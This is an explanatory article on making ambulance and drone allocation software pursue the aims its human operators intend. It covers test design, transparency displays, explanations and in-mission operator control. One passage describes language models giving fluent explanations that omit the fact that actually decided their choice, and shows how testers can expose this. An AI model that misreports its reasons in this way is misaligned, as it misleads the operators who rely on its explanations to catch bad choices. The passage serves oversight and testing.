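Almost any allocator would do well on the incidents in the first row, including one that follows the closest-idle rule. The 58 disagreements in the second row hardly matter, because either vehicle would do. The 38 disagreements in the third row may affect who survives, but they make up less than 4% of the incidents.

Another allocator could match the dispatchers in 796, 54 and 50 incidents respectively. It would also score 90%, but it would agree with them in every case where aims conflict. The overall figure doesn't show this difference, so a service should decide which incidents are hard before it sees the results, and report those separately. An alignment score calculated over all 1,000 incidents would have the same weakness.

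Even full agreement on 50 hard cases is limited evidence. An allocator that made an unacceptable choice in 5.8% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 50, since $0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$. Collecting more cases is slow. The Swedish trial ran for nearly four years and yielded 1,245 usable cases, all low-priority.

### Building cases that force aims apart

Invented cases can include conflicts that a service rarely sees. For example, a single rescue team might be 12 minutes from a critical patient and four minutes, in the other direction, from two moderately injured patients who are together. The drive between the two places takes 16 minutes, and the team spends 12 minutes at each. The critical patient has a 50% chance of survival if the team goes there first and 20% otherwise. The other two each have a 99% chance if the team goes to them first and 95% if they wait.

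| Objective | Critical patient first | Pair first | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 30.7 min | 13.3 min | Pair first |
| Patients reached within 15 min | 1 | 2 | Pair first |
| Longest wait | 40 min | 32 min | Pair first |
| Expected survivors | 2.40 | 2.18 | Critical first |

An operator who goes to the critical patient scores badly on three of these measures and well on the fourth, which is a reason to score every choice under several objectives, including some that the allocator doesn't use. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (2025) also points out that triage involves more than survival, so a service might add rows for pain or lasting disability.

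The analyst can learn more from the case by changing one fact at a time. If the pair's chance of surviving the delay falls from 95% to 84%, the two plans are expected to save the same number of people. An operator who switches plans at about that point seems to be choosing by the number of survivors. One who still goes to the critical patient when the pair's chance is 75% either gives that patient extra weight or doesn't believe the figures, and it's worth asking which.

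A similar case can test when operators would send the last vehicle rather than hold it. In this case, one ambulance is free, another will be free in 20 minutes, and someone who has fallen at home has waited 50 minutes. The analyst can lengthen the wait or worsen the injury until the operator releases the ambulance. Some operators may refuse to release it for any low-priority call because their service keeps an ambulance for life-threatening ones, as the two Swedish regions typically do.

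Several operators should answer each case separately, because they may disagree. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* (2025) used 15 telephone-triage scenarios, and the share of nurses who agreed with the reference experts ranged from very low to very high depending on the scenario. If operators split evenly on a case, either choice by the allocator will match about half of them, so the service has to decide which choice it wants before it can judge the allocator on that case.

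A well-designed set of cases can be short. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) showed how to build a "driver's test" that checks an agent's values against a person's with as few questions as possible. They proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough for an unlimited range of situations, and they tried the methods in simple grid worlds and simulated driving. Their exact tests assume an agent that pursues its aims rationally. An optimiser with a written formula may come close to meeting this assumption, but a language model that changes its answer when somebody rewords the question does not.

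### People who ignored the official score

*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes an objective gap that Forest and colleagues encountered in an experiment on planning missions for several military drones. Six participants used an algorithm to help plan attacks on targets of known value and risk. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the total value of the targets and minimise mission time. Some versions of the interface also let them adjust the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, time and the share of missiles used.

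The plans that scored best on value and time alone came from an interface that did not let people change the algorithm's objective. In discussions afterwards, participants said that they had set their own limits on risk and had considered more than value and time, so lower scores on those two measures do not necessarily mean that people made the plans worse. Forest and colleagues thought risk and distance had probably influenced the choice of plans. The interface that gave participants the most control over the objective received their highest ratings, and they trusted its solutions more.

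Six people are too few to show how common this is, and people may justify a poor plan afterwards with better reasons than it deserves. Scoring each plan on all five factors helps to check their explanations. If a person's plan takes longer but is safer, the explanation is plausible. If the algorithm's plan is better on every factor, the person either made a mistake or cared about something that isn't on the list.

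The participants had up to 15 minutes to plan, and the algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds per search. A dispatcher with a caller on the line has much less time to weigh risk and distance, so more of the odd choices in a dispatch record may be slips.

### Sorting the disagreements

In the 1,000-incident example, 38 disagreements need an explanation. The people who review them should see only what was known at the time, and shouldn't know which choice was the software's or how the patient fared. Otherwise they may defend a colleague, or condemn a reasonable choice because it turned out badly. An invented result might look like this:

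| Cause | Cases | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 14 | The allocator changes its choice once it has the missing fact | Supply the fact, or leave such cases to operators |
| Different aim | 11 | Another weight or measure reproduces the operators' choice | Change the objective function |
| Missing hard limit | 5 | Operators reject the option whatever it gains elsewhere | Add the limit |
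| Operator error | 8 | Reviewers with the same facts prefer the allocator's choice | Keep the allocator's choice and consider training |

Missing information should be the first cause to check for, because it can look like any of the others. A dispatcher who passes over the nearest ambulance because its crew is exhausted will seem to have strange priorities if the record doesn't include the crew's condition.

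The direction of the disagreements can also help show whether an allocator's aims differ from its operators'. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety of an Emergency Physician Collaboration With a Nurse Triage Phone Line* covers 15,196 calls in which a doctor reviewed advice from a nurse's triage software. The doctors agreed in 56.0% of calls, lowered the urgency in 34.0% and raised it in 10.0%. Random errors would probably be more balanced, so the software may be more cautious than the doctors. But it had advised immediate care, its most urgent category, in 73% of the calls, and a doctor who disagreed with that could only lower the urgency. Before concluding that the software's aims differ from the doctors', an analyst should look at the calls where the doctor could have either raised or lowered the urgency.

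To find out whether a different weight would resolve a disagreement, the analyst can calculate where the choice flips. In the rescue-team case, going to the critical patient first saves that patient 20 minutes and costs the other two 36 minutes each. If each of the critical patient's minutes counts $w$ times as much as one of theirs, the choice flips at

$$w = \frac{2 \times 36}{20} = 3.6$$

If the weight is very close to the flip point, a small change in conditions can reverse the choice. At a weight of 3.5, the software chooses the pair, but if treating them takes one minute longer than planned, the flip point drops to about 3.4 and the software chooses the critical patient instead.

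Repeating this for all 50 hard incidents shows how much a better weight could achieve. Suppose the allocator matches the operators in 12 of them at its current weight of 3, in 18 at a weight of 6, in 23 at 10 and in 19 at 20. Raising the weight to 10 then resolves the 11 cases in the "different aim" row. The remaining 27 need new data, a hard limit or no change, and raising the weight further to match them makes other choices worse. Where a formula has several weights, the analyst should also vary them together, because two small changes can flip a choice that neither flips alone. The analyst should then test the new setting on incidents not used to choose it, including routine ones, where it may have made the allocator's choices worse.

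### Poor optimisation or the wrong objective

An allocator may also disagree with operators because it pursues its own objective badly. To judge that, a service needs to know the best score that anyone could have achieved. Jagtenberg and colleagues calculated one for the Utrecht region by giving a solver the complete list of calls in advance. It minimises

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{j} p_{cj}\,x_{cj}$$

where $x_{cj}$ is 1 if ambulance $j$ goes to call $c$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p_{cj}$ is 1 if that ambulance would take more than 12 minutes and 0 if it wouldn't. Every call gets exactly one ambulance, and no ambulance can do two jobs at once. The solver handled 24 hours of calls in a fraction of a second.

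The calls came from a simulation of the region, with 1,000 sequences for each set-up, but a service could run the same calculation on its own records of real incidents. The closest-idle rule produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as the hindsight solution. The ratio was about 2.5 with 10% fewer calls and 3.0 with 10% more.

No live system could close the whole gap, because some of it comes from knowing future calls in advance. Jagtenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two towns 13 minutes apart, each with one ambulance. A call comes from the first town, and the dispatcher sends that town's ambulance. Every later call happens to come from whichever town has no free ambulance, so every later patient waits too long. Sending the distant ambulance to the first call would have made only that call late. But if each later call had come from the opposite town, that choice would have been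 the disastrous one. A benchmark that relies on knowing future calls is therefore a poor way to judge a dispatcher's individual decision.

A service can test whether late arrivals are the right thing to count by showing operators the hindsight solution, along with the calls the solver knew about. If operators would be happy with those choices and the allocator falls well short of them, the forecasts or the optimisation need work. If operators object to the hindsight solution, a better optimiser will only bring the allocator closer to choices they don't want.

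Operators could reasonably object in Utrecht, because the solver counts all late arrivals equally, however long the wait. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's training examples for San Francisco are instead hindsight solutions that minimize mean response time. A service could compute hindsight solutions for both aims and measure how much optimizing for one worsens the other, without forecasting errors affecting either result.

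### Outcomes nobody observed

Replay can show that the allocator would have sent a patient a different resource, but not what would have happened to the patient as a result. The recorded outcome can also mislead. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) describes a patient whom a nurse rates as urgent and who recovers because treatment comes quickly. The recovery makes the urgent rating look like a mistake, and it makes software that would have kept the patient waiting look better than it is.

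The vital signs in the Swedish trial partly avoid this problem, because crews normally measured them for every patient, including those who waited. But crews reached those patients later, when their condition might have changed.

*AI as an intervention* (2025) also recommends off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of new choices from records of old ones. A simple version uses only the cases in which operators chose what the allocator would have chosen, and gives more weight to the rarer choices. If dispatchers sent the more distant ambulance in one of every ten comparable calls, each of those calls counts ten times. The estimate can be badly wrong if dispatchers sent the distant ambulance because the caller sounded calm and nobody recorded that reason, since those patients would probably have done well anyway. This version also can't estimate the results of a choice dispatchers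 never made, because there are no records of it.

Operators also behave differently once they can see the software's choice. When the Swedish dispatchers could see which patient the software ranked highest, they sent the ambulance to that patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% when they couldn't see the ranking. A silent run would therefore have overestimated how often dispatchers disagreed with the live system, giving 46% of cases instead of 19%.

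The change seems to have helped. The patient with the worst vital signs got the first ambulance in 68.3% of cases, up from 62.5%, though the result is so close to the threshold of statistical significance that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can move it to either side. The software also displayed whether its confidence was high or low, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%), even though its top patient had the worst vital signs in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and only 67.4% of low-confidence cases. The hidden comparisons could not have revealed this habit, because dispatchers saw no confidence marker during them.

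## Showing operators what the allocator is pursuing

The Swedish dispatchers could see which patient the software ranked highest and how confident it was, but they couldn't tell from either what the ranking was meant to achieve. To notice an objective gap during an incident, operators have to compare the software's objective with their own, and they may have only seconds to do it.

### One recommendation, shown two ways

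Suppose a man has collapsed in the street and two ambulances could go. In its barest form, the recommendation might read "Send ambulance 22. Score 0.83." The dispatcher can accept or reject this but has nothing to check it against. A fuller version might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Item | On the screen |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Ambulance 22, arriving in 11 min |
| Aims, in order | Arrive within 12 min, then keep the region covered |
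| Limit | At least five ambulances stay free: met |
| Runner-up | Ambulance 14, arriving in 6 min |
| Given up | This patient waits 5 min longer |
| Gained | The north keeps its only ambulance (10% chance of an urgent call there before another is free) |
| Not known | Whether the patient is breathing, whether either crew is due to finish |

The allocator uses the same order of aims as the Utrecht method, so it treats six minutes and 11 minutes as equally good. If the man is in cardiac arrest, the Valenzuela curve puts his chance of survival at about 23% after six minutes and 8% after 11. Keeping ambulance 14 in the north can't make up for that 15-point loss. Even if the possible second patient were also in cardiac arrest and an ambulance reached them immediately, a 10% chance of a call times a 56% chance of survival is less than six points. The dispatcher can't do this calculation during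 a call, but seeing "5 min longer" next to "10% chance" is enough to make them question whether the delay is worth it.

The five minutes appear in the "given up" row only if the designers choose to show a measure that the formula ignores. Both ambulances meet the first aim, so a display built only from the allocator's own scores would show two ticks for arrival and a better coverage figure for ambulance 22. That display would be accurate but would hide the gap. The service's statement of intent is a good place to look for measures that the formula leaves out.

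The "not known" row can also mislead. A dispatcher who has just heard that the man isn't breathing might enter this and expect the recommendation to change, but it won't if the formula doesn't use severity. A careful design would therefore list facts the software lacks separately from facts it has but doesn't use.

### What it is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known guide to what such a screen should contain is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and others at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on an older account of how people keep track of a situation, by perceiving its elements, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, sets out the model's levels:

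| Level | What the operator sees | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, status and proposed action | Send 22; the two aims |
| 2 | Reasons, constraints and trade-offs | The limit; ambulance 14; the north |
| 3 | Expected results and how uncertain they are | Arrival times; the 10%; what isn't known |

Chen and her co-authors suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its expected result (level 3). Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. Omitting level 2 seems risky for finding objective gaps, because that level holds the alternatives. A dispatcher who sees only "Ambulance 22, arriving in 11 min" could accept it without knowing that another ambulance could arrive in six minutes.

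*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people directing unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong once outside information, such as the commander's intent, was considered. The experiment is especially relevant here because the software's plan could be reasonable on its own terms and still not be what the commander wanted.

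The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added reasons, using text and a wheel whose wedges showed how much factors such as speed and coverage mattered. The fullest also pointed out what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the success rates for the two fuller displays and the size of each improvement, from which the first row follows:

| Display | Accepted a right plan | Rejected a wrong plan |
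|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The software's plan was right in five of every eight missions, so always accepting it would have been correct 62.5% of the time. People chose correctly in about 68% of missions with the simplest display and 86% with the fullest, and neither workload nor response time increased. But even with the fullest display, people accepted about one in five of the wrong plans, and software that is wrong this often gives them more reason to stay alert than a good allocator would.

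Adding more information helped less in other early experiments. In one that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy with advice from software. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they were shown the reason for a change of route, such as dense fog. Adding the time of the fog report cancelled the improvement, perhaps because people didn't know how to interpret it.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, which they selected from 1,714 search results. They found a generally good effect on performance when people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could step in. The effect was weaker when people only watched. Just two of the experiments found an increase in workload, and one of those traced it to the amount of text. Twelve of the 17 used participants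 who weren't experts, mostly students or local volunteers, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

In one of the few studies with experts, licensed nuclear operators supervised automation that ran a whole plant. When extra screens showed what the automation was doing, the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, operators did better when the information appeared beside the component it described. This suggests showing dispatchers the reason for an allocation next to the ambulance on the map or in the call list, not on another monitor.

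In a later experiment, 34 professional navigators supervised a system that steers ships clear of collisions. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that reports the experiment, found effects on situation awareness and performance but none on workload. This makes it less likely that only students benefit, though navigators usually have longer to decide than dispatchers.

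### Displays that compare plans

Researchers in Western Australia tested side-by-side comparisons in more detail in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The screen showed the percentage weights for speed, fuel use and avoiding detection, such as 80, 10 and 10. The fuller version also used bars to compare the two plans on each aim, outlined the better one in green and marked which conditions, such as rain, the software had taken into account. The software's recommendation was wrong in a quarter of missions.

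The fuller display made people faster and more accurate, and they reported less workload. But the whole gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, when the software had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its bar.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments that used the same or a very similar task. Fuller displays again helped people accept good advice but did not reliably change how often they rejected bad advice. They also made people more inclined to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports similar findings from a meta-analysis by Sargent and others: a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and greater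 dependence on the automation.

People may take an explanation as a sign that they needn't check the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could check the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. Those with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

Mercado and colleagues' participants did become better at rejecting wrong plans, and the difference may come from what the displays showed. People can easily overlook a missing rain symbol because they have to notice something that isn't there, whereas a sentence saying that the effect of fog is uncertain gives them something specific to look into. That is the best argument for the "not known" row, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including how often the software was wrong.

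A general confidence rating doesn't show what might be wrong with the advice, and it seems to be a poor substitute. About half of the 131 students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning it was right 90% or 60% of the time. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and overall they did no better than students who saw no rating. The Swedish dispatchers hardly reacted to their confidence marker.

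Showing only the comparison, without a recommendation, doesn't solve the problem either. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people studied the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when it came with one.

### What the extra seconds buy

The mock-up contains about 75 words. At four words a second, a dispatcher would need nearly 20 seconds to read it. By the rough estimate given earlier, that delay would lower a cardiac-arrest patient's chance of survival by about two percentage points. In the experiments, fuller displays usually didn't slow people down, and in the pooled analysis people decided faster with them. This is only partly reassuring, because people who are more inclined to agree will also decide faster.

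Time pressure makes people use automated advice less accurately, whatever the display. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds, and accuracy was lower with 12. The fuller display improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm done by the shorter time.

Hiding the details behind a button would save time, but operators who need them may not press it. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants who could choose the fuller display asked for it in only 41% of missions, even though it appeared immediately and didn't clutter the screen. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. An objective gap can occur in a case that looks easy, where operators would be less likely to open the details.

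A better compromise might be to always show one line when the allocator passes over the nearest ambulance: "Send 22 (11 min). 14 is 5 min closer but held for the north." The line takes about four seconds to read. It would rarely appear on the most urgent calls under a policy like the optimised two-tier one described earlier, which seldom passed over the nearest suitable ambulance for high-risk patients. When several people are waiting, the line should also name whoever will wait longer as a result. In the opening example, ambulance A was the nearest to both patients, and the dispatcher needed to know that the man would wait two minutes more.

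This design suggestion is untested. It helps only if the dispatcher can at least override the choice by sending the other ambulance.

### Rules that people can read beforehand

If a rule is short enough, operators can study it before a shift, when taking time to read it doesn't delay a response. In *Learning Emergency Medical Dispatch Policies via Genetic Programming* (2023), MacLachlan, Mei and colleagues worked with Wellington Free Ambulance in New Zealand to produce dispatch rules written as formulas. One reason they give is that a service can interview a dispatcher about their reasoning after a fatal decision, but can't do the same with a model that nobody understands.

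Genetic programming starts with random formulas, tests each one in a simulation, recombines and alters the better ones, and repeats the process. Here it started with 1,024 formulas and ran for 51 generations. The formulas covered five decisions, including which ambulance to send to a new call and whether a newly free crew should take a waiting call or return to a station. On the largest of three artificial datasets, rules evolved together for all five decisions cut the urgency-weighted response time by 69% compared with hand-written rules that approximate the service's practice.

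One of the evolved rules, simplified for crews with advanced skills, can be stated in two sentences. A crew that can carry a patient takes a waiting call if any urgent call is in the queue. A crew that can't carry a patient takes a waiting call only if an urgent call is in the queue and another ambulance is waiting for backup.

A dispatcher can find a possible objective gap in this without seeing any incidents. If no ambulance is waiting for backup, a skilled crew without a stretcher goes back to a station while an urgent call waits. MacLachlan and colleagues say this matches the practice of using transport ambulances as much as possible and keeping the more mobile crews in reserve. But it could violate the statement of intent suggested earlier, which forbids leaving a life-threatening call waiting while a suitable free ambulance stays in reserve. That depends on whether such a crew counts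 as "suitable", which the service can decide at a meeting instead of during a call.

Another evolved rule chooses which waiting call a free ambulance should attend, and it doesn't use urgency. It favours calls with other ambulances nearby and calls that will take longer to finish, among other things, which helps keep the fleet available. Yet the rule performed well on an objective that gives urgent calls more weight. A reader can see from the formula that a seriously ill patient could wait behind somebody with a minor injury. The service has to run the rule on many days of calls to find out how often this happens and whether the better availability makes up for it.

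Reading the rules also doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a dangerous one. Some of the formulas for deciding whether to answer a new call at once did well in training but failed on new days. They often failed to send backup to urgent calls, so crews that couldn't carry a patient were stuck at the scene. Across the largest dataset, the average score for this group of rules was nearly twice as bad as for the hand-written ones, and in one of its ten test scenarios it was about ten times worse. MacLachlan and colleagues found the cause by analysing what the rules did in the simulation.

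The formulas could be up to eight levels deep, so they could contain far more terms than anyone can hold in mind, and the study didn't test whether dispatchers could understand them. Still, a service that can publish its rule on one page has less to explain to the public afterwards than one that relies on a screen full of bars.

### Explanations written after the choice

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any allocation, even if that reason did not determine its choice. When it explains a choice it has already made, it produces text that fits the situation and the choice but may omit the fact that decided it. Reasoning the model writes before its answer can also leave out something the answer depends on.

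Some designs guarantee a mismatch between the model's explanation and the actual reason for a choice. In the voting method described earlier, the patient with the severed artery lost because the software subtracted one set of votes from another. The model could give a sensible medical explanation for any of its answers, but none would mention the subtraction. In Kitware's software, a model rates the options and a separate formula chooses one by comparing the ratings with somebody's profile, so the model's reasons for a rating aren't the reason for the choice.

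Tankelevitch, Kosch and Welsch (2026) point out that interfaces increasingly show a model's reasoning as a form of transparency, but it is unclear how people use that reasoning to solve problems. An operator who reads that a patient was "chosen because of the risk to her airway" may check that the risk is real and then accept the choice. That check would not reveal whether the software actually chose her for another reason, such as her address.

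Testers can look for such mismatches before the software goes into use by changing one fact at a time and running the case again. If the model still chooses the woman when her airway is clear, but not when she lives in another district, the explanation was wrong. Testers need to run each version many times, because a language model may not give the same answer twice.

A simpler solution is possible when the allocator uses a written objective function. The software can fill in the rows of the mock-up from the numbers it used to choose, so operators see the actual aims and scores. If a language model then turns the rows into a sentence, a program can check that the vehicles and times still match those in the rows. This works less well for a policy learned from examples, because the written objective was used only in training.

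### Trust with and without an explanation

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, studied explanations in triage as part of DARPA's In the Moment programme. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through a paid-task website. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios, then rated their trust in hypothetical decision-makers who had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. One group could open explanations with a button, another saw them automatically, and a third got none.

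Agreement raised trust, with an odds ratio of 1.87 (p = 0.02). If half of the ratings would otherwise have been above some point on the scale, agreement would raise that share to about 65%. Withholding explanations had an odds ratio of 0.64 compared with putting them behind a button, which would lower the share from half to about 39%, but this result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Showing explanations automatically made almost no difference compared with the button (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.82).

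Smith and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that explanations have the most effect when people already agree with the system. The tests of whether the effect depended on agreement were far from significant (p = 0.89 and 0.36), and the estimates, though weak evidence, suggest the opposite. The 0.64 applies to people who disagreed with the decision-maker. The same model gives about 0.90 for those who agreed, so withholding explanations mattered less to them.

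The decision-makers were hypothetical, so the explanations couldn't record how anyone had decided. Participants who trusted a decision-maker more after reading an explanation were responding to how reasonable it sounded. The ratings therefore can't show whether an explanation helped anyone notice a choice they should have rejected. If an allocator's objective differs from what operators intend, an explanation that raises trust without exposing the difference makes operators less likely to catch it.

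## Letting operators redirect the allocator during an emergency

An operator who notices an objective gap needs a way to act on it before the emergency is over. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a care home at night, and some residents depend on electric oxygen machines whose batteries last two hours. The dispatcher wants an ambulance to stay within five minutes of the home until the power returns. The allocator's objective function takes no account of the home, so the allocator will send the nearest ambulance to any call that comes in. Depending on the software, the dispatcher might be able to change this in any of five ways (the times are rough guesses):

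| Form of control | What the dispatcher does | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one choice | Sends another ambulance whenever the allocator picks the one near the home | 5 s each time | The dispatcher misses one |
| Add a task | Enters "stand by at the care home" | 15 s | The task has the wrong priority |
| Switch mode | Selects "power cut" | 5 s | The mode changes other things too |
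| Change weights | Raises the weight on covering that district | 10 s, plus choosing a number | Dispatches change all over the region |
| State the aim in words | Says "keep an ambulance within five minutes of the home until the power is back" | 5 s to say, 30 s or more to plan and check | The software misreads the sentence |

An override works well for a single odd case because the dispatcher doesn't have to understand the objective function or explain the decision. But the override leaves that function unchanged, so the allocator will make the same kind of recommendation for the next similar call. A record of overrides may reveal the pattern later, but too late to help during the current emergency.

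An operator who adds a task states the need and leaves the choice of vehicle to the software. If the task's priority is too low, the allocator drops the standby as soon as ambulances run short. If it is too high, the crew stays outside the home even if somebody in the next street has a cardiac arrest. Removing a task is just as quick, but the allocator can't raise the priority of a removed call if the patient gets worse.

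A prepared mode is a set of weights, tasks and limits that the service puts together beforehand and can test by replay. Clare and colleagues describe Playbook, an early example for drones, in which Miller and others grouped common tasks into "plays" for an operator to choose from. It worked in an experiment, but they thought a fixed list might be too limiting when conditions change quickly. For instance, a "power cut" mode written for a whole district might hold an ambulance near each of six care homes when only one has lost power.

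Weights are harder to use under pressure because their effects are hard to predict. Raising the weight on the district makes an ambulance more likely to stay nearby, but it doesn't guarantee arrival within five minutes, and it also holds ambulances back for every other address in the district.

A dispatcher can state the time limit, the end condition and an exception such as "unless somebody nearby stops breathing" in a single sentence. But software has to turn that sentence into tasks, weights or limits, and the dispatcher has to check the result.

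### Changing priorities in the middle of a mission

Forest and colleagues had let people adjust weights while planning in advance, and Clare and colleagues tested the same idea during a mission. They recruited 30 students and researchers with an average age of 21, one of whom had military experience. Each participant supervised two scout aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft in two simulated 20-minute missions. The vehicles had to find and track ten hidden targets and destroy the hostile ones when the rules allowed. The rules stayed the same throughout one mission, while participants received new rules every five minutes in the other.

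Ten people used a fixed objective function. Another ten could choose one priority at a time from a list of five: covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The last ten could select any combination of the five.

Participants couldn't give orders to individual vehicles. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves using an auction introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). Each vehicle picks the tasks that would add most to its own plan's score and bids the amount each would add. Neighbouring vehicles then compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. These two steps repeat until the assignment stops changing.

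Suppose drone X would gain 10 points by searching a wood and 5 more by then searching a beach. Drone Y would gain 7 points by searching the beach and 3 more by then searching the wood. X outbids Y for the wood, 10 to 3, and Y outbids X for the beach, 7 to 5. The points come from the objective function, so changing one of its weights can change bids and assignments across the whole fleet.

Selecting a priority gave it a weight of 1.0, and deselecting it gave it a weight of 0.05. Twenty points on a deselected aim therefore counted as much as one point on a selected aim, so deselected aims mainly decided between plans that were otherwise about equal. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it. With even a small positive weight, the planner could have raised its score by scheduling an attack whenever the armed aircraft had no higher-scoring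 task. Participants also had to approve every weapon launch. An emergency service could similarly give calling off a search a weight of 0 until somebody asks for it.

The designers allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, but this meant nobody could rank the aims. Ten minutes into the changing mission, the rules ranked tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. People limited to one priority at a time could enter only one of these aims, and those allowed combinations could enter all three, but only with equal priority.

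The interfaces made no significant difference to the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed. But a simple comparison of two groups of ten has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement.

Combined priorities seemed to help people keep track of the situation. Participants received messages that let them work out whether unknown targets were friendly or hostile, and those with combined priorities reclassified these targets correctly more often than those with the fixed objective (p = 0.003). They also answered more questions about the mission correctly. Clare and colleagues call this difference significant too, although its p-value of 0.057 is slightly above their threshold of 0.05.

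The extra control didn't noticeably increase workload. The groups were busy for similar shares of the mission and reported feeling similarly busy. In the mission with changing rules, people with combined priorities replied faster to two chat questions than people with the fixed objective. They also rated their performance and confidence highest, but they were no more satisfied with the software's plans, and one of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

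When the rules made searching the top priority, participants who chose one priority at a time found the most targets in the first five minutes. But they changed the objective 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 for those who could combine priorities. Three of the ten people who chose one priority at a time destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface had no effect, all three would fall in this group only about 3% of the time. Clare and colleagues suggest that the constant changes made mistakes more likely. The zero weight couldn't prevent these mistakes, because the planner scheduled attacks only after a participant had selected attacking as the priority, and the participant also had to approve the launch. A hard limit that only the command centre could lift would have prevented them.

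The participants were mostly students, so the experiment can support the claim that novices with about 45 minutes of preparation can use a few checkboxes under time pressure without obvious overload. It is much weaker evidence about controllers who have years of habits and must answer for what happens. An earlier experiment on the same test bed found no difference between people with and without military experience, which is slightly reassuring. A bigger limitation is that the five priorities closely matched the measures participants knew they would be judged on. They had little reason to want anything else, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone has a priority that isn't on the list, such as protecting a care home.

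### When to interrupt a busy operator

Software can also prompt operators for their preferences, but each prompt takes attention from other tasks. In Clare and colleagues' system, a button flashed and a sound played whenever the planner found a plan that scored at least 5% better. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that in an earlier experiment, more frequent prompts had raised workload and lowered performance. Most operators changed the frequency when they were able to set it.

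One simple rule is to ask only when uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses this rule for a robot that has to work out somebody's goal, such as which dish to prepare. The robot asks if

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\,\log n$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, $n$ is the number of possible goals and $C(t)$ is the cost of interrupting $t$ seconds after the last question. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

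Suppose the robot is choosing between two possible goals and the cost falls from 1 to 0.3 over a minute. If one goal has an 80% probability, the left side is 0.72 times $\log 2$, so the robot waits until 24 seconds after its last question. At 95%, the multiplier is 0.29, and the robot never asks. That may be sensible for a breakfast task, but the rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do, and a 5% chance of sending the only rescue boat to the wrong village justifies a question.

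Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to predict when a question would be useful. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the objects it detected. In one session, they received no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, the trained software tended to send alerts when it predicted the robot would make little progress alone and that help would make a difference.

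| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

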